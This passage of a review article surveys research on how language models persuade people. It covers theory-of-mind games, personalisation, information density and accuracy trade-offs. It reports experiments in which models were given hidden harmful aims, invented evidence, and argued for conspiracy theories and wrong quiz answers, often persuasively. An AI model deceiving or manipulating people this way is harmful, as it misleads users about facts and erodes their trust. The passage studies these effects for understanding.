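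Failing to ask questions also doesn't fully explain o3's results, since it asked the bot an average of 4.7 questions per hidden game. It may have asked too late, because a persuader can't take back a fact once it is disclosed. In the earlier study, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. However, o1-preview disclosed too much in only about an eighth of hidden games, so most of its losses must have had another cause, such as never mentioning the two facts it needed.

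The bot's behaviour may also have put o3 at a disadvantage. People normally volunteer relevant information in conversation, and models learn from a lot of such conversation. A person who disliked fast AI development would probably object as soon as o3 praised it, whereas the bot merely repeated the fact. But human persuaders did better with the same bot, so its behaviour can explain the gap only if models depend more than people do on a listener's cooperation.

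Classification errors are a less likely cause. A human rater checked 74 messages from the three experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something and 3 of the 17 that asked something. Such errors could make a persuader lose some games, because the bot would ignore a fact it should have accepted. But GPT-4o also classified o3's messages in the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of the time.

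### Tests of newer models

OpenAI released o3 well over a year and a half ago, and newer models have done better on related tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by acting instead of talking. For example, to make Liam believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, a model could bring him into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move the machine. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Ava think that Liam thinks the machine is in the kitchen, and some tasks combined several goals.

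GPT-5 completed 350 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 209. The 40 human participants, who had first passed two simple practice tasks, scored between the two models. This is good evidence that at least some language models can plan several steps ahead around what others believe. But the characters did whatever the model told them, and the model did not have to discover any preferences. In that respect the tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 was already strong.

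Some details also suggest that GPT-5 and people solved the tasks differently. Slater and colleagues turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong on 102 of the false-belief tasks, yet it had succeeded on 74 of those 102 when it had to act rather than answer questions. Its success rate also varied more than people's when the researchers changed a task's setting, for example from a hotel to a military base. The underlying problem stayed the same, so a general method should have worked about equally well in every setting. The researchers say that shortcuts could explain some of the model's success.

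Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, looked more closely at whether models keep track of what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each received a profession and had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one might be a surgeon and the other a sailor, with the words "scalpel", "anchor", "knot" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "knot" makes sense because it relates to both. If only the surgeon knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, the surgeon should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of anything surgical. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose the common, unrelated word, "house".

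Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the smaller models did so only about 20% to 30% of the time when just one player knew. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was instructed to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. Players usually failed here by choosing a word connected with their own profession, as if their partner shared their private information.

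This resembles o3's habit of praising A before finding out what the target likes, and is further evidence that instructions can bring out reasoning a model doesn't use by default. The test is small, with ten games for each combination of model, condition and instructions. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows anything, because the researchers didn't tell the players how the words were chosen.

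### Personal data in debates

If modelling the listener improves persuasion, giving a model information about the listener should help. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people. Each participant was assigned a side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and debated it for about ten minutes with another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

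Participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812) when they were not equally persuasive. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents with the data did slightly worse than those without it, though this could also be due to chance.

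These figures don't establish that GPT-4 gained a lot from the data, although the original paper concluded that it had. The result was significant for one version of GPT-4 and not for the other, but only a direct comparison can show whether the two versions differ, and the original comparison contained a calculation error. In the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the personalised version still raises the odds by an estimated 48.7% over the ordinary one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped considerably or not at all.

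An analysis of the debates found that GPT-4 used about as much analytical and emotional language with the data as without them, so any benefit probably came from its choice of arguments rather than its style. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for tailoring.

Other experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones, regardless of how many personal attributes it used. A later experiment with 76,977 people found that personalisation had only a small effect.

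Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what people in particular groups believe. Either would make tailoring by age or party useless, but a persuader could still gain from understanding a particular listener. A man's age and party would not reveal, for example, that he refuses a flu vaccination because he blames the last one for making him ill. Experiments that add demographic data to a prompt leave out most of what a good listener would learn from the conversation.

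### Predicting how a listener will react

Someone with a good model of a listener should be able to predict how a conversation will affect that listener. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as selling risky products, or meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the initial rating, and predicted the final one.

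The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions could account for only about 14% to 21% of the variation in the actual changes. The typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everybody would have done nearly as well by this measure. GPT-4o consistently underestimated how far people would move towards agreement, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B consistently overestimated it.

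Telling the models about each participant's background and personality made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. This fits the weak results for personalised messages, though here the models could already read everything the participant had said.

Shen and colleagues did not test human judges on the same task, so it is unclear whether a correlation of 0.46 is good or poor by human standards. The task was also easier in one respect than a persuader's, because the models saw the participants' replies, which may have shown that they were changing their minds. A persuader has to estimate an argument's effect before using it.

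The researchers also checked whether automatic detectors of manipulation or unethical persuasion could identify the conversations that changed people most. Almost none of the detectors' scores correlated with the size of the change. The exception was the general persuasiveness rating from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, which had a correlation of only 0.14. A detector can recognise guilt-tripping in a message without any information about whether a particular listener will respond to it.

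### Traces of the listener inside a model

A model's internal activity might contain information about a listener that its messages don't reveal. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for such information in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, while it read persuasive conversations. They used linear probes, which calculate:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one point in the text. Training adjusts W and b, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities, such as the probability that the listener has been persuaded. Because a linear probe can do little calculation of its own, its success suggests that the activity already contains the information in a fairly simple form. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, with about 100 examples of each type.

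The probes could often detect whether persuasion had succeeded, even in real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. They were most accurate around the middle of these conversations, when people usually said whether they would give. In artificial conversations, they were most accurate near the end, when the decision came. The probes were therefore mostly detecting a decision the listener had already expressed, which is much easier than predicting one.

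Results for the listener's personality were mixed. Probes did best at estimating extraversion, but directly asking a model worked better for conscientiousness. Low readings for agreeableness and high readings for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, identified many of the people who would refuse to donate. However, in one conversation the neuroticism reading fell to its minimum when the listener agreed to donate. Personality does not change that fast, so the probe was probably measuring how the conversation was going.

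Llama was also only reading these conversations. A model whose internal activity reflects a listener's reluctance may not use that information when it writes its own messages. Testing whether it does would require altering that activity while the model is persuading someone.

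## What makes language models persuasive

In MindGames, o3 persuaded many people while asking them almost nothing, and in most experiments personal data has made models only slightly more persuasive. Much of the models' success must therefore come from something other than detailed knowledge of the listener. It might be an ability that still involves understanding, such as knowing which facts bear on a question, or something simpler, such as producing a lot of text quickly.

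### Size, training and instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on what makes language models persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted 9 minutes on average. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because it let the researchers estimate separately how much a model's size, training, instructions and information about the listener mattered.

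| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same program with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
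| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than 3.2 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training.

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. One taught models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference to their persuasiveness. The other used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's belief. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive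 as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on similar information along with demographic details, or gave all of this information to the reward model. None of these methods added more than 1 point.

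Each model also received one of eight instructions. The most successful told it to provide facts and evidence. Two others did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening. Both depend heavily on attention to the other person, so the result suggests the models either gained little from such attention or were bad at it.

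### Counting factual claims

To see why the instruction to use facts worked, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a count they call information density. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Instructions that produced more claims generally produced more persuasion. The average correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, though with so few instructions the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions in the experiments, information density (the number of claims) accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, or 75% among models post-trained by their developers. These percentages describe variation between conditions, not between individual people.

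The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make arguments clearer or more relevant. The reward model's results suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. In the open models, using the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. Unless the extra claims were unusually persuasive, most of the gain came from some other quality of the chosen replies.

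### The loss of accuracy

The researchers also had a model with access to web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.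 Across all conditions, models moved people by an average of 9.4 points and made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

The more persuasive models and instructions tend to produce less accurate claims, but the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) goes a little too far in summarising this as a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate, since an inaccurate argument need not be more persuasive than an accurate one. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive, although such a small increase is a weak test of what lying can do. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once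 the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on supplying facts quickly, models should beat even very skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited ordinary members of the public, debaters, the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

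| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the models, read the models' instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what a model would have written. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

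The coached debaters matched the models only when the models had to write at a debater's length and speed (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits cut the models' factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants rated the restricted models about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

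Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers then tested whether it could also explain the gap between models and people, using a regression of roughly this form:

Yᵢ = α + βXᵢ + γ log(Cᵢ) + δHᵢ + εᵢ

Yᵢ and Xᵢ are the participant's final and initial attitudes, and Cᵢ is the number of claims the persuader made. Hᵢ is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for a model, so δ is the difference that remains between people and models when they make the same number of claims. When the researchers left out the restricted models, δ was −0.9 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1. The number of claims could therefore account for most of the models' lead. Confident wording helped explain a model's advantage in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, but it could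 not explain the lead here, because these models used fewer emphatic words than people did.

With the restricted models included, δ became +1.4, which is weak evidence that people persuaded more per claim than the models did. The coached debaters' results also suggest this. Their extra 1.6 claims per conversation were a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Cutting the models from 37 claims to 12 reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. If persuasiveness depended only on the number of claims, the debaters' effect would have been about 3.6 points smaller than the restricted models'. The debaters either chose better claims or persuaded people in ways that can't be measured by counting claims.

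### Donations to charity

In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had previously raised £824,297 for the charity. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, so the model's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimated difference of 14.7p is more precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. More people donated after talking to the model, and those who donated gave more.

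In the earlier petition experiments, conversations full of information were relatively ineffective at getting people to act. The donation result is compatible with this if it matters which facts people hear as well as how many. Someone deciding whether to give may care more about what £1 buys than about the charity's history. But the researchers gave the model only one strategy, so they can't say how much the choice of facts contributed. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

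### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

The models' clear lead seems to conflict with a review of earlier studies. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They put the results on a common scale with Hedges' g:

g = J × (average for models − average for people) / standard deviation

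J corrects for small samples and is close to 1 in large ones. The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so models and people were about equally persuasive on average. If attitudes in the 2026 experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points would be a g of about 0.18 to 0.33.

The results behind this average differ widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Their search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven, people read a single message, so the model could not answer objections. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation moved people further than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Two of the 12 comparisons measured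 only perceived persuasiveness.

Conversation does not explain the whole difference. Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, subject and model together and found that single messages scored 0.49 lower on the g scale than conversations. But the same analysis implies that a Claude 3 model discussing politics in a conversation would score 0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015, no more persuasive than a person. The analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results and also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, so it may be fitting noise.

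Newer models and better instructions probably account for much of the rest. All the models in the 2026 attitude experiments received the instruction to use many facts, which had worked best in 2025. Newer models may also use more facts when given similar instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued on 60 of the 707 issues from the *Science* experiments, with the same persuasion prompt. It made 2.01 factual claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier experiments.

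### What the listener contributes

People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some participants thought they were talking to another person, and others knew they were talking to an AI.

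Participants who knew they were talking to an AI changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they don't expect to persuade, and that arguing strengthens a person's own opinion by making them think of reasons for it. Consistent with this, the AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, or when they had the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when they read a message they could not answer.

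In these experiments, the same model wrote for both groups with the same aim, and only the label differed. The extra persuasion came from how listeners reacted to the label, so it can't be evidence that the model understood anything.

This seems to contradict de Wynter and Yuan's finding that an audience changed its opinions less when it knew AI was involved. But their listeners could not reply, and Tomaino's account predicts that knowing about the AI gives it no advantage in that situation. The account does not predict a disadvantage either, but the audience groups were too small to establish one. Tomaino's design better tests how the AI label affects persuasion in conversation.

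Labelling a speaker as an AI or a human doesn't always change how persuasive they are, even in conversation. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. One possible reason is that people expect an expert to be as hard to persuade as a machine, so they argue with neither. They may think an ordinary participant with a view about morning exercise is easier to persuade.

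People can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing this intent made a chatbot less persuasive, perhaps because people become more critical when they expect persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants which partners were human, but the models' long, instant replies were a strong clue. Some of the models' lead may therefore have come from participants who guessed they were talking to a model and stopped arguing. The limits on length and speed made the models seem 7.5 points out of 100 more human, so these limits may have made participants argue more, as well as reducing the number of facts in the replies. The experiment can't separate these effects.

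Long, fast replies may also have left people less time to think of objections. Attitudes that people form without much thought usually fade faster, but the models kept at least as large a share of their effect as human persuaders did. Among participants who returned 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Relevant facts or sheer volume

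One reading of these results is that a model persuades by choosing relevant facts, which takes understanding. A list of true but irrelevant facts would not convince anyone to support a sugar tax. The persuader has to see that a drop in sales of sugary drinks after a price rise supports the tax, while a drop in the world price of sugar doesn't. A system that can do this quickly on hundreds of issues seems to have a causal model of many subjects.

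Experiments on conspiracy theories give this reading some support. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then argued against it, and participants' average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. But when they told it to be brief, which halved the number of words and reduced the number of claims from 26 to 18, belief fell by 13.8 points. In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the believer had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

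Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount, which their results allow but don't establish. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. If each halving of the number of claims reduces the persuasive effect by 2.6 points, as the limits on the models in the debater experiments suggest, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce it by about 1.5. That is about the largest reduction consistent with their results for the brief model. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed sources, precise details and logical arguments all at once, so its effect doesn't show which of the three had influenced people.

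In a small comparison reported in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders and gave more practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands. This makes it hard to tell how much of its persuasiveness came from the amount it wrote and how much from the help it gave. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

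The other interpretation is that language models persuade mainly through the number of claims they make. Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways this could happen. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one reason that appeals to the listener, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The second possibility would explain how a model could do well without knowing much about its listener. Suppose that 5% of the available facts about a policy would change a particular person's mind. If a persuader picks n of them without knowing which ones those are, the chance of including at least one is about:

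P(at least one) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 5 facts the chance is 23%, with 12 it is 46%, and with 37 it is 85%. A persuader who understood the listener well could pick the right fact the first time, but one who can mention 37 facts in 15 minutes has little need to. In MindGames, where saying too much could lose the game, o3's habit of disclosing facts before asking questions hurt its performance. But in an ordinary political conversation, a fact that doesn't interest the listener may do little harm.

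Listeners also don't seem to examine the facts very closely. In the 2026 experiments, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who can't tell which claims are false may also have trouble telling which ones support the conclusion.

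Even so, a model has to find facts that are on topic and support the right side. That may take less understanding than it seems to, because a keyword search can also find facts about sugar taxes. The two readings differ on how much more persuasive a model becomes by choosing well among on-topic facts.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

Costello and colleagues propose varying the amount of evidence separately from features such as how it is selected and personalised. One such experiment could start with a pool of, say, 200 true statements in favour of each policy. Participants would first write down their reasons for opposing the policy. They would then receive either 5 or 30 statements from the pool, chosen at random, by a keyword search based on their reasons, or by a language model that had read their reasons. A separate program would rewrite all the statements in the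 same plain style and send them at the same speed.

The table uses invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts. Each cell gives the change in belief with 5 statements, then with 30.

| How the statements are chosen | Only volume matters | Volume makes up for poor choice | Choice matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 3 / 4 |
| By keyword search | 4 / 10 | 6 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
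| By a language model | 4 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

If only volume matters, it makes no difference who chooses the statements. If volume makes up for poor choice, the model has a large advantage with 5 statements and none with 30. If choice matters most, the model still has an advantage with 30. An extra group could read 5 statements padded to the length of 30, to check whether people respond to the number of facts or the amount of text.

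Such an experiment would be affordable. If the part of people's answers that their starting beliefs don't predict has a standard deviation σ of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d of 2 points between two groups requires this many people in each:

n = 2 × (2.8σ / d)² = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 2)² = 882

The six main groups would need about 5,300 people. Testing whether the model's advantage is 2 points larger with 5 statements than with 30 would take twice as many, still far fewer than took part in the *Science* experiments.

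The comparison between the model and the keyword search is the most directly relevant to understanding. If the search did just as well, choosing persuasive facts would take little more than matching words. If the model did better on many issues, especially with people whose objections shared few words with the facts that answered them, its choices would be hard to explain unless it had some grasp of how the facts bear on the objections.

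## Whether models persuade better when they argue for the truth

In the political experiments published in 2025, the settings that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. This finding does not settle whether true positions are easier to argue for than false ones, a question that bears more directly on understanding. A model that persuades people by conveying an understanding of the subject should do better with true positions, because they have more real evidence behind them and are easier to defend against follow-up questions. Truth should matter little if the model persuades by fluent wording alone, since it can write equally fluently for either side.

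Comparing how well a model persuades when it argues for true and false claims is an imperfect test of understanding, because a capable liar understands the subject too. Someone who wants to convince a town that a sound bridge is about to collapse will do better if they know what makes bridges collapse. A model that argues equally well for both sides may therefore understand a great deal. An advantage for the truth doesn't necessarily show understanding either. It may come from listeners who already half know the right answer, or from post-training that makes a model reluctant to argue for falsehoods.

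### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

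The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to make things up, it moved people about equally far toward the truth and away from it. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the truth's average advantage extended only to about 1 point. But very large changes were more common toward the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, and in 7% of those who heard the case for it. The newer models in the table showed no consistent pattern. Gemini 3 Pro moved people further when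 arguing against the theory, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 moved them further on average when arguing for it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two thirds, while arguing against one worked about as well as it did without that instruction. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory but did not. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of what it had been without the accuracy instruction.

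With GPT-4o, then, arguing for the truth was clearly more persuasive on average only when the model could not use false evidence. Listeners did not screen out the false evidence themselves. The experiment also shows that the model's false claims were not simply mistakes. Under the new instruction, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so GPT-4o could evidently tell many true claims from false ones, an ability that Frankfurt's account requires of a liar but not of a bullshitter.

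Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points. For example, aircraft do leave white trails and governments have carried out secret experiments, but neither fact shows that the trails contain drugs. Listeners need a causal model of the subject to see that the facts don't support the conclusion, and many lack one.

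In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, reduced this proportion even when told to argue for the theory.

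The difference in sharing appeared even among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, this advantage for the truth comes from the listeners' caution and is weak evidence about the model. The experiment measured only intentions to share, since nobody published a post.

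Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its original level. The correction came immediately, which would rarely happen outside a study.

### Paid quiz takers

Quiz questions have definite answers, so they separate truth from falsehood more clearly than conspiracy theories, a few of which turn out to be true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes an experiment with 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned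 money when the quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. People gave the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. The gap between these figures overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people working alone already got 70.2% right. The relevant measure is how far each persuader moved accuracy from that level.

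From a baseline of 70.2%, accuracy can rise by at most 29.8 points when a persuader argues for right answers, but can fall by up to 70.2 points when a persuader argues for wrong ones. The table therefore shows each change both in points and as a share of the largest possible change. DeepSeek v3 was tested in a second experiment with partly different questions, in which people working alone got 75.3% right.

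| Persuader | Gain from right answers | Share of possible gain | Loss from wrong answers | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 41% | 15.1 | 22% |
| People | 7.8 | 26% | 7.8 | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 34% | 17.5 | 23% |

The models lowered people's accuracy by more points when arguing for wrong answers than they raised it when arguing for right ones. As a share of the largest change possible, though, all three persuaders had a bigger effect when they argued for the truth. This second measure is fairer to persuaders who argue for right answers, but it probably overstates their persuasiveness, because people who would have answered wrongly were likely less sure of themselves and so easier to persuade.

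The models also became less persuasive during the quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about 1 point of that lead per question. Most of the decline occurred when it argued for wrong answers, where its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. Its success rate when arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. Human persuaders showed no decline with either kind of answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). Some of them apparently noticed that Claude was wrong and trusted it less.

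The researchers also examined whether wording could explain Claude's lead. Claude used words that express complete conviction, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", more often than people did, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. In an analysis of five features of the text, only this one accounted for a significant part of Claude's lead, about 1.4 of 7.9 points. A persuader can write "definitely" before a right or a wrong answer, so this part of the lead requires no grasp of the subject. But it is a small part, and the researchers did not vary the wording experimentally. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

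### What the listener already knows

The conspiracy experiments may have found so little advantage for the truth because they deliberately recruited undecided people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were sure of their answers as well as people who were not. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. People working alone chose the right answer only about half the time.

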